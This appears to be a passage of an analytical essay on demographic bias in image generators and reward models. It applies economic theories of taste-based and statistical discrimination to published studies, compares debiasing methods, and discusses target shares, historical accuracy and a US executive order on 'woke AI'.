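They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, making 500 pictures per occupation with each of four neutral prompts. For comparison, they took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions named it. Their measure is

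amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

For engineers this gives 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.6 points for version 1.4.

The way people write captions explains this. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, and people stated it more often when it was unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose that 20 out of 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. About 6 women and 56 men would then have captions that don't state their gender, so women would be only a tenth of the people described simply as "a mechanic". A generator that shows 10% women for that prompt has learned who the word usually describes when the caption doesn't mention gender.

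The engineers fit this explanation. Women made up 40% of those whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the rest, which is the share the model generated. The apparent amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer:

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.7 |
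| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Similar captions that don't state a gender | 4.4 |

When the study used training captions as prompts, amplification was only 0.7 points, or 2.1 points for captions that don't state a gender. So these models mostly reproduced their data. Some amplification remained, especially for prompts asking for "a portrait photo of" someone, where it was still 8.7 points in the fairest comparison. The study excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training and generated pictures, and it couldn't separate the effect of the text encoder, which was trained on other data.

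A belief that is accurate about captioned pictures can still be badly wrong about people. The models in *Newer Is Not Fairer* showed women far less often than they appear in the American workforce, and someone who asks for an engineer probably isn't asking for what is typical of captioned pictures. An economist would call this inaccurate statistical discrimination if the generator's job is to represent real engineers. The belief is close to accurate if the job is only to imitate captioned pictures, which is what the training rewards.

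### When the prompt names the group

An employer who discriminates only for lack of information should stop once they have it. When a prompt explicitly names a group, the image generator doesn't have to infer it. If the picture still shows someone from another group, a lack of information seems a poor explanation, and something like a taste becomes possible.

Luo and colleagues found such a case in BiasIG. Models failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but could draw the reverse pairing. The OECD's *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) records a similar failure by Meta's image generator in April 2024. VentureBeat reported that a journalist at The Verge tried dozens of times to get a picture of an Asian man with a white woman, but the generator repeatedly produced two Asian people. The only picture with the right races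 showed an Asian woman with a white husband.

Luo and colleagues call this pattern "directional discrimination". A generator that couldn't combine two races in one picture should fail at both pairings, so the direction of the failure needs explaining. They also suspect that models draw couples badly because the training data has too few pictures of several people together, and one pairing could be scarcer than the other. They cite a 2017 Pew Research Center report as evidence that the two pairings are about equally common, but the report found that white men with Asian wives clearly outnumbered Asian men with white wives among newly married Americans. The failing prompt therefore probably describes the rarer picture.

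An early example has the same weakness. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports that the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting" produced a visibly disabled woman listening in a meeting, while "a blonde woman leading a meeting" produced what it described. The second result shows that the model could draw a woman in charge, but not whether its training data included enough disabled women in charge for it to draw one.

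Rewording the prompt is a useful check for taste-based discrimination, because a dislike of a group shouldn't depend on word order. In *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (2024), Stable Diffusion drew a Black monk in all 50 images for "Black monk" but an Asian monk in all 50 for "monk who is black". It also drew a Hispanic family every time for "a Hispanic family celebrating Lunar New Year", but only once in 50 for "Lunar New Year celebration by a Hispanic family". The model drew these people reliably when the group came first, so its other results look like a failure to connect words correctly.

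### Following requests for and against a stereotype

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. They wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts describing the same scene, where one prompt leaves an attribute open, one requests the stereotype and one requests its opposite. For example, the three prompts might ask for a person, a Black person and a white person sprinting on a track. The researchers chose scenes where the model Qwen-Image tended towards the stereotype, so the results don't describe ordinary prompts.

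Qwen-Image followed 72% of requests for the stereotype and 48% of requests against it. The gap was widest, at 97% to 54%, in scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype. In those scenes, 31% of the pictures for requests against the stereotype showed it anyway. Every sampled picture for "a woman mover helping with relocation" showed a man.

A similar gap could appear without resistance if the generator sometimes misses a word. Suppose it misses the added word 46% of the time, whichever group the word names, and then makes its usual picture. If that picture always shows the stereotype, requests for the stereotype will always succeed, while requests against it will fail 46% of the time.

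| | Expected if the generator misses the word 46% of the time | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for the stereotype that succeed | 100% | 97% |
| Requests against it that succeed | 54% | 54% |
| Requests against it that show the stereotype | 46% | 31% |

The example matches the 54% because it starts from that figure, but the rest of the gap follows without assuming aversion to any group. Scenes with no stereotyped default also fit this explanation, since requests in both directions succeeded about equally often, at around 38%. That rate may be lower because some attributes, such as nationality, are hard to show in a picture.

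This doesn't rule out something more like a taste, because the generator may miss "woman" before "mover" more often than it misses equally unusual words with no social meaning. A good test would compare the mixed couple with a neutral pair that is just as rare in the training data. If the failures come from poor composition, they should also become rarer as models get better at combining words, and Luo and colleagues did find fewer explicit-prompt failures in more advanced models. Dai and colleagues tested requests in both directions only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. They tested GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 with neutral prompts, and both still leaned towards stereotypes.

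So the case for taste is weak. The results for couples are the best evidence for it, but the rarity of one pairing and ordinary trouble with composition can explain them at least as well.

### Can a program have a taste?

One objection is that the question makes no sense for an image generator. Becker's employer gives up money to avoid a group. A generator has no money, no preferences and no awareness of giving anything up, so nothing it does can be taste-based.

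Economists can reply that they don't observe an employer's feelings either. Becker's coefficient describes an employer who acts as if a worker cost more, whatever the reason. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) similarly defines a taste-based discriminator as someone who acts as if dealing with one group brought a different payoff, which could come from preferences, costs or misperceptions. On this view, we need only ask whether the behaviour fits this pattern.

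The reply justifies the word "taste", but it makes the test harder to pass, because the pattern includes a price. The nearest thing to a price in an image generator is how strongly someone has to steer it to change its output. Sambandham and Schön, for example, had to steer nurses about twice as strongly as carpenters to change their gender. That measures how strong a default is, but it can't show whether the default resembles a belief or a dislike, since a confident guess would also take strong steering to overturn.

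Training gives a generator something like a payoff, because it penalises errors in predicting noise. But that penalty applies equally to all groups, so a systematic preference for one group would have to come from the training pictures, or from later training on scores that people helped to create. In both cases, the taste is that of people rather than the generator.

### How past tastes enter the training data

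Rambachan and Roth show that, contrary to the usual assumption of "bias in, bias out," whether a program that learns from prejudiced decisions becomes biased depends on what it learns to predict.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, all with identical written records. In each group, 40 applicants have an ability of 60, 40 have 70 and 20 have 80. A manager learns each applicant's ability in an interview that leaves no record. The manager hires applicants from group A with an ability of at least 70 but, out of dislike for group B, requires at least 80 from its applicants.

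| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 60 | 20 |
| Average ability of those hired | 73.3 | 80 |
| Prediction by a program that learns how well hired people perform | 73.3 | 80 |
| Prediction by a program that learns who gets hired | 60% | 20% |

A program trained on performance data has records of only the exceptional people from group B, so it overrates and favours the group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. If the program is instead trained to copy the manager's decisions, it reproduces the manager's dislike of the group. They found the same contrast when they used records of New York police searches to simulate searches that were more or less biased against African Americans.

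Reversal needs several conditions, including outcomes that people measured fairly and information that the manager had but the data lacks.

Image generators are much more like programs that copy decisions, because they learn to reproduce existing pictures and don't learn who would have made a good chief executive. If boards refuse to promote women, or editors prefer to publish pictures of men, fewer pictures of female executives reach the training data. The generator then shows few female executives, although its training involves no dislike of women. This looks like statistical discrimination by the generator, but the statistics result from other people's taste. Bohren, Hull and Imas would call the inherited part of this discrimination systemic.

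Something like reversal could still affect how the generator depicts each group. If only unusually commanding women became chief executives, their pictures might show commanding poses more often than the men's. The share of women would still reflect the boards' prejudice, even if they looked more authoritative. This is speculation, but it shows how the share of women and the way they are depicted could have different causes.

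Online pictures also show more gender bias than online text does. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared Google Images with news text for thousands of social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour". They collected the pictures in August 2020, before image generators were widely available. Across 685 occupations, men's average share was about 54% in American labour statistics and 57.5% in the pictures, while the text leaned towards neither gender. They attribute the skew partly to what people choose to show on their blogs, and partly to which news audiences prefer to read and which pictures they prefer to buy.

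### Raters as Becker's customers

Audiences also influence generators directly, through reward models. A reward model is a program that scores pictures, often after learning from people's choices between them. Developers use the scores to filter training data, fine-tune a generator or select the best of several pictures.

In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a program adjusts a picture to raise its score. They started from noise that, given a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", produced a person of a particular race and gender. The program then changed the noise step by step to raise the score. As a control, they used Incompression, a measure that rewards fine detail and wasn't trained on any pictures.

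| Score that the program raised | Black people who became white | White people who stayed white |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86% | 99% |
| ImageReward | 81% | 97% |
| CLIP | 33% | 87% |
| PickScore | 8% | 78% |
| Incompression | 10% | 90% |

HPS, ImageReward and PickScore all learned from human preferences. PickScore changed few Black people into white people, but raising its score increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

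A developer who uses such scores is in much the same position as Becker's shopkeeper whose customers avoid black salespeople. The developer may have no prejudice, but pictures that raters like less get lower scores. Competition won't correct this if rivals are trying to please the same people. Maximising a score can also amplify a mild preference. If raters chose a white doctor in 55 of every 100 comparisons, a program that always selected the higher-scoring picture could show a white doctor every time.

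But the raters may be acting on beliefs as well as tastes. Someone choosing the better picture of a doctor may prefer the person who looks more like the doctors they expect. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared reward models' scores for pictures of people who differed mainly in race or gender. The gender gaps followed American employment figures, with men tending to score higher for male-dominated jobs and women for female-dominated ones. The gaps shrank when uniforms and backgrounds showed what the person did. That is roughly what we would expect if the reward models were using gender to judge whether someone fits the job, and it is harder to explain as plain dislike.

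The reward models' results for race look more like a taste. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest", so expectations about doctors can't explain this. But some of the preference may predate the human ratings. HPS is a further-trained version of CLIP, which learned mainly from captioned web pictures and also tended to make people white. PickScore's results differed from the other two models', so learning from human preferences doesn't always produce the same racial bias. The experiment also optimized pictures strongly for high scores, so a commercial generator that optimizes less strongly for a reward model's scores might change much less.

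### Language models that hire

Some programs do make the kind of decision that economists study. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 language models on candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's qualifications and group. Models trained to follow instructions and human norms selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

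Wang and colleagues also compared ten of these models with versions that hadn't had the extra training. The training had increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. The effect for race runs opposite to the one in HPS and ImageReward, so training on human judgements can favour different groups depending on who is judging and what they are judging.

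The information test is easier to apply here because researchers can remove part of a candidate's record. When work experience was missing, the trained models penalised women, Black people and disabled people more. This resembles statistical discrimination, since the same gap counted as a worse sign for these groups. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the implied beliefs about the groups are accurate. With an image generator, researchers have no equivalent qualifications to vary, which is one reason the taste or belief behind its output is much harder to identify.

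### Do balanced pictures change the viewer?

A skew in pictures might change what viewers believe, whatever its source. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 1,881 Americans. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts for 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and saw four Stable Diffusion XL pictures for each. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women.

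Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. Someone who sorts faster when "genius" shares a key with "he" than when it shares one with "she" gets a positive score, which indicates an association between men and brilliance.

| Pictures that participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
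| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four went against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Balanced pictures made no significant difference in either study that included them. Pictures that all went against the stereotype lowered the score in Study 1. In Study 2 they lowered it only narrowly compared with seeing no pictures, and not significantly compared with seeing objects. The effect disappeared in Study 3. Sim and colleagues suggest that political news in early 2025 may have made people less receptive, but chance is a simpler explanation. Compared with seeing objects, the average reduction over the three studies is only about 0.04, roughly a tenth of the typical variation between people.

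The stereotyped pictures didn't raise the score either, and none of the sets of pictures changed how strongly people said they associated genius with men. So the experiments don't show that stereotyped pictures do harm while balanced ones are useless. A few dozen pictures in one sitting may be too few to change a lifelong association in either direction.

Guilbeault and colleagues did find that pictures affect the gender associations people report. They asked 423 participants to search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of occupations, then rate which gender they associated with each one. On a scale from −1 for women to 1 for men, the picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from neutral than the text group's. For example, the text group rated "model" −0.32, while the picture group rated it −0.62. Guilbeault and colleagues call their results on implicit bias only suggestive.

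The two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict. Guilbeault and colleagues showed people examples of who does a job and immediately asked them who does it. Sim and colleagues asked about brilliance, which is less directly related to what the pictures show. Pictures may change people's beliefs about who works in an occupation more easily than their opinions about what men and women are like. If so, balancing the groups might correct a belief, or create a false one where the real workforce isn't balanced, without changing taste much.

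People also disagree about what they want to see. When Sim and colleagues asked participants which policy they preferred, 44% chose pictures that match the real workforce and 32% chose equal numbers. Only 1.3% wanted pictures that exaggerate real differences. Stable Diffusion XL does this for software developers, since women make up 2% of the developers it shows, compared with about 20% in the American workforce. Raters who support accurate or equal numbers in general could still choose the more typical-looking doctor each time they compare two pictures, and a reward model learns only from those choices.

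Neither study tested leftover cues. Sim and colleagues varied the number of women and men but not what they wore or did, and their prompts asked for faces, so the pictures had little room for a desk or a notepad. No published experiment seems to have shown viewers equal numbers of male and female executives while changing only who sits behind the desk. It is therefore unknown whether a balanced set of pictures in which women still hold the notepad teaches viewers the old stereotype, weakens it or has no effect.

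## What would show that the bias has been removed, and should every cue go?

A generator that shows equal numbers of male and female chief executives may still give the women notepads, show mostly men when the prompt mentions a desk, or draw a man when a user asks for a woman. Each of these failures can occur without the others, so a developer who says that debiasing has removed a bias needs evidence on four conditions.

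| Condition | What to measure | An invented generator that passes but is still biased |
|---|---|---|
| Shares: groups appear in the chosen proportions | Each group's share of the pictures for a neutral prompt | Half the executives are women, but most of them hold notepads |
| Cues: irrelevant cues are equally common in every group | How often men and women have each cue, for the same prompt | Men and women have the same poses, but 95% of the executives are men |
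| Context: irrelevant details in the prompt don't change the shares | The shares for the same job with and without each detail | 95% of the executives are men whether or not the prompt mentions a desk |
| Instructions: the generator follows explicit prompts equally well for every group | How often it draws the requested group in the same scene | It draws a woman whenever a user asks for one, and otherwise only men |

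### Testing the conditions

The share of pictures showing each group is the easiest to test. With 100 pictures per job, each share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Testers should report each job separately, so that opposite skews don't cancel out.

Cues take more work to check. A test can't show that a difference is exactly zero, so the developer has to say how large a difference would be acceptable. Showing that a pose is equally common among men and women to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 pictures of each. Testers also have to label the gender of everyone pictured, much as a company using Pope and Sydnor's method has to record people's groups to remove the influence of those groups. Many small differences can add up, so it also helps to crop out the heads and see how often a program can guess the gender from the rest of the picture.

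The conditions on cues and context are not equivalent, because a generator doesn't respond to the word "desk" by choosing among the executives it already draws. If it did, and men and women sat behind desks equally often, adding the word would leave the shares of men and women unchanged. Adding "male" or "female" to prompts at random can also keep the shares steady, even while most of the women still hold notepads.

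Nearly all debiasing methods target the share of each demographic group in the pictures. Context-bias control also targets context, as does Plitsis and colleagues' extra training on prompts found by search. FairCritic can correct a stereotyped role if its language model detects one. BiasMap's mitigation separates gender from occupation inside the model, but its tests don't count cues in the finished pictures.

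Researchers pay much less attention to whether models follow instructions, although Dai and colleagues' benchmark measures how well they follow requests for and against a stereotype. Switching debiasing off for prompts that specify a demographic group stops it from overriding the user's request, but doesn't help a model that already has trouble drawing a female mover.

### Changing the person and nothing else

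Park and colleagues designed Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA) to change a person's group and leave the rest of the picture alone. With earlier methods, they saw that changing a successful man's race could also give him a more run-down house, a problem they call "entanglement."

EFA first picks a group at random, with each group equally likely. It then modifies cross-attention, in which each region of the picture normally divides its attention among the words of the prompt. EFA adds words for the chosen group, and a small network uses the unfinished picture to set how much attention each region gives them.

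Suppose the region around the face gives 60% of its attention to "chief" and 40% to "executive". If the network assigns a quarter of the attention to "female", the split becomes 45%, 30% and 25%. The network should assign nothing to "female" around the desk, so the split there stays at 60% and 40%.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the training pictures, and an outline marked the person in each. The network learned "female" from noisy pictures of women. When the prompt also described a woman, a penalty discouraged the network from adding anything. When the prompt described a man, the network still had to help recover the woman, with a penalty for adding attention outside her outline. After training, EFA doesn't need the outlines.

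Park and colleagues tested EFA on 36 occupations, with 160 pictures of each. An imbalance of 0 means the pictures show equal numbers of men and women, and an imbalance of 1 means they all show one gender. The similarity score measures how closely each picture matches the one the original model makes from the same starting noise.

| | Gender imbalance, job only | Gender imbalance, job and workplace | Similarity to the original, job only |
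|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.71 | 0.71 | – |
| UCE | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Tossing a fair coin 160 times for each occupation would also give an average imbalance of about 0.06, so EFA could hardly have done better on average. It stayed balanced when the prompt added a workplace, such as a hospital for the nurse, while the three older methods in the table got worse.

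There were exceptions. Park and colleagues report that the gender imbalance for guards rose from 0.16 to 0.41, so one gender's share went from 58% to about 70%. EFA also worked poorly for changing race when the original picture had no clear face.

A developer who looked only at shares might have chosen a different method, an older technique called Concept Algebra that Park and colleagues strengthened by specifying the target genders. Its imbalance fell to 0.02, but its similarity score was only 0.73.

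### Does keeping the picture keep the stereotype?

If EFA worked perfectly, it would meet the condition on cues, because men and women would inherit the same mix of poses from the original pictures.

It would keep the link between a job and its cues. If the original nurses were young, smiling women, the new ones would be young, smiling women and men. Smiling would no longer suggest that a nurse was a woman, but nurses could still look more junior than doctors. This would satisfy someone who objects to how the generator depicts women, but not someone who objects to how it depicts nurses.

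EFA's effect on cues in practice is less clear. The outlines used in training cover the whole person, including clothes and hair, and the pictures of women came from a model that is itself biased in how it depicts women's clothes. The network could therefore learn some feminine clothing along with "female". Park and colleagues say that clothing and accessories change very little, and their examples support this, but they don't count any cue separately for men and women, and a single similarity score could easily miss a small cue such as a notepad.

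Their method would make a good test fairly easy. Researchers could generate a male and a female version of each picture from the same starting noise, then count how often the clothes, pose or objects differ.

EFA could also cause prompts that specify a gender to fail. Part of its training teaches the network to produce a woman when the prompt asks for a man, so if a developer left EFA on for "a photo of a male nurse", it might turn half of the men into women. The occupation tests used only neutral prompts, so they did not check for this.

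### Does balancing make the pictures worse?

Debiasing is less attractive if it makes pictures less faithful to the prompt. Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, studied this by trying 50 settings of each method, with 100 pictures per setting. One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both fairness and utility and better on one of them. The settings that no other setting beats form the Pareto frontier.

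All the pictures came from one prompt, "The face of a nurse". Utility was the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Fairness was normalised entropy, which for two genders is

fairness = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of women. Equal shares score 1, a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.47, and only one gender scores 0. The last column below converts the fairness scores back into approximate splits.

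| | CLIP score | Fairness | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, default | 0.230 | 0.09 | 99% to 1% |
| Fair Diffusion, best match to the prompt | 0.235 | 0.70 | 81% to 19% |
| Fair Diffusion, most balanced | 0.234 | 0.95 | 64% to 36% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, default | 0.236 | 0.06 | 99% to 1% |
| DeCoDi, best match to the prompt | 0.240 | 0.37 | 93% to 7% |
| DeCoDi, most balanced | 0.225 | 1.00 | 52% to 48% |
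| FLUX, default | 0.225 | 0.00 | 100% to 0% |
| FLUX, most balanced | 0.229 | 0.24 | 96% to 4% |

Fair Diffusion, which builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, improved both scores, so by these measures balance was possible without a trade-off. DeCoDi, the method from *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, builds on Stable Diffusion XL and involved a trade-off. Bochernitsan and colleagues say its whole frontier beats the default Stable Diffusion XL, but by their own figures, three of its six settings match the prompt less well than the default does.

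The CLIP score is a poor measure of quality. DeCoDi had the best frontier, but its pictures often looked distorted or "cartoonish". CLIP may also be biased. If it associates nurses with women, a good picture of a male nurse will get a lower score, and debiasing will seem to reduce quality more than it does.

Fairness here concerns only shares, so the frontiers can't show whether a more balanced setting has fewer stereotyped cues.

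### Choosing the target shares

The entropy score also makes equal shares the target, because only equal shares score 1. If one nurse in eight were a man, a generator that showed exactly that share would score 0.54.

The choice of target greatly affects what a user sees. Many tools return a few pictures at a time, so this table shows how often four pictures of software developers would all show men. The workforce figure and Stable Diffusion XL's share come from Sim and colleagues.

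| Share of women | | Chance that all four are men |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, or the share in the population | 50% | 6% |
| Share in the American workforce | 20% | 41% |
| Stable Diffusion XL's default | 2% | 92% |

Workforce shares suit a user who wants to know what an occupation looks like now. They may also carry past discrimination into new pictures, and in Coate and Loury's model, an accurate expectation about a group can help keep it in its current position. Equal shares avoid this but give a false impression of who does the job. That may be fine in a careers leaflet for schoolchildren but misleading in a report on the labour market.

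For race, equal shares depend on how someone draws the categories. The target for black people would be 25% with the four groups that Plitsis and colleagues used, but 14% with seven groups. Population shares don't have this problem, because merging two groups adds their shares. But someone still has to choose a population, and the American and world populations give very different targets.

None of these targets would justify showing 2% women. But no target can suit every purpose, so it would help if developers stated theirs and let users change it.

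Developers also need a target for how often each cue appears. They could aim for men and women to wear suits equally often, or as often as each group does in real offices. Equal rates make sense for sitting behind the executive's desk, where a difference suggests rank, but less sense for wearing skirts.

### When history settles the question

Some prompts don't name a group, but the facts still determine who should be in the picture. In 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for historical figures got people of the wrong race or sex, and Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

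In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem with 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants. They added instructions about diversity to the prompts, then used software to label the faces. One measure is how often a picture is right about whether each demographic group was present. If a picture of America's founding fathers wrongly includes a black man and an East Asian man, it is wrong about two of the seven racial groups, so its accuracy is 71%.

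These are the results for DALL-E 3 with an instruction that anyone could have been a participant, whatever their race or gender:

| | Accuracy on race | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Diversity instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 79.3% |

The instruction made the pictures less accurate, as critics of Gemini would expect. The paper's main figure is an 11% fall in accuracy, though one set of its gender results is identical for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error. The generator was also often wrong without the instruction. When a language model looked up the facts and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose above its level without the instruction.

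The harm came from applying one instruction to every prompt. A request for the founding fathers names no race, but it does specify particular people, so a developer should treat it like a prompt that names one. OpenAI's 2025 generator nearly always depicted the expected people when tested on prompts like this, so a generator can vary its pictures of doctors without misrepresenting history.

### The American executive order

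The Gemini episode became part of the case for *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July. The order doesn't name Gemini, but it describes a major model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers. It also describes a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. If the description is accurate, that model failed the condition on instructions.

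The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One practice it objects to is the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could include balancing. But it allows developers to build in ideological judgments if users ask for them or can easily find out about them, so a company that balances its pictures openly may comply.

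The order's main examples concern pictures, but it applies only to purchases of language models. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies to use the same guidance for image tools also, "where practicable". The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The order was still in force in late October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump's 'truth-seeking'*, reports that the Pentagon called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October. A new contract clause from the government's main purchasing agency is milder than earlier drafts. According to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, it drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" but lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry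 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret that phrase in very different ways.

A standard of accuracy can support debiasing as well as count against it. A generator that shows 2% women among software developers is inaccurate, and correcting it would mean showing more women.

### Is there a group without its cues?

The condition on cues assumes that we can compare men and women while holding everything else equal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption rests on a mistaken view of what a social group is.

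They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants did. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A common test for discrimination is to hold the department fixed and check whether sex still makes a difference. This treats sex as a standalone trait and the choice of department as one of its effects.

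Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society. They compare them to going to Sunday Mass, which helps make Catholicism what it is and isn't an effect of some separate Catholic trait. If all Catholics gave up such practices, "Catholic" would mean something different.

They also imagine a college that rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be unfair, but it wouldn't be like sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning. Sex discrimination is especially wrong because of everything society attaches to sex, and the usual method tries to hold those things fixed.

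If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, removing every gendered cue from a picture of a female chief executive wouldn't reveal how the generator treats women as such, because there would be no woman left to compare. Their argument also threatens the distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination, as they point out in a note. If what women typically do is part of what the group is, it is harder to tell an employer who dislikes women "in themselves" from one who judges them by what women typically do.

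The argument has good replies when applied to pictures. Counting how many men and women hold notepads doesn't require a theory of what gender is in isolation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that an individual can lack a typical feature, such as a Catholic who skips Mass. Similarly, a woman behind a desk is still recognisably a woman. The argument is therefore much stronger against removing every cue than against changing a particular one.

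A cue shouldn't necessarily stay just because it is part of a group's meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want a world in which maths is no longer "a male-y thing", and in their conclusion they present changing what a group means as the promise of anti-discrimination work. A developer who shows more women in charge could be doing that on a small scale, but counting can't settle which meanings ought to change.

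### Cues that identify and cues that rank

Some cues, such as a woman's long hair, mainly indicate which group a person belongs to. Others mainly suggest the person's rank, competence or character. For example, a woman taking notes at another person's desk looks like that person's subordinate.

There are practical reasons to keep cues that identify a person's group. Without them, users couldn't tell whether a generator had followed a request for a female chief executive, and auditors couldn't count the women. Removing them could also make everyone look like the group that used to dominate the pictures. If women appeared in charge only with men's haircuts and suits, that wouldn't be much of an improvement.

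Developers could look for cues that signal rank by covering the faces and asking viewers to rate how much each person seems to be in charge. If the men still get higher ratings, the pictures probably contain such cues. But viewers may recognise a woman from her hair and rate her lower for it, even if she is behind the same desk. Changing one cue at a time would show how much each one matters. If long hair alone lowers the rating, the problem is the viewers' beliefs about women, and giving the women in the pictures shorter hair would give in to those beliefs.

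A cue that only identifies people can still become a stereotype if it appears too often. A headscarf can show that a woman is Muslim, but a generator that puts one on every Muslim woman leaves out the many who don't wear one.
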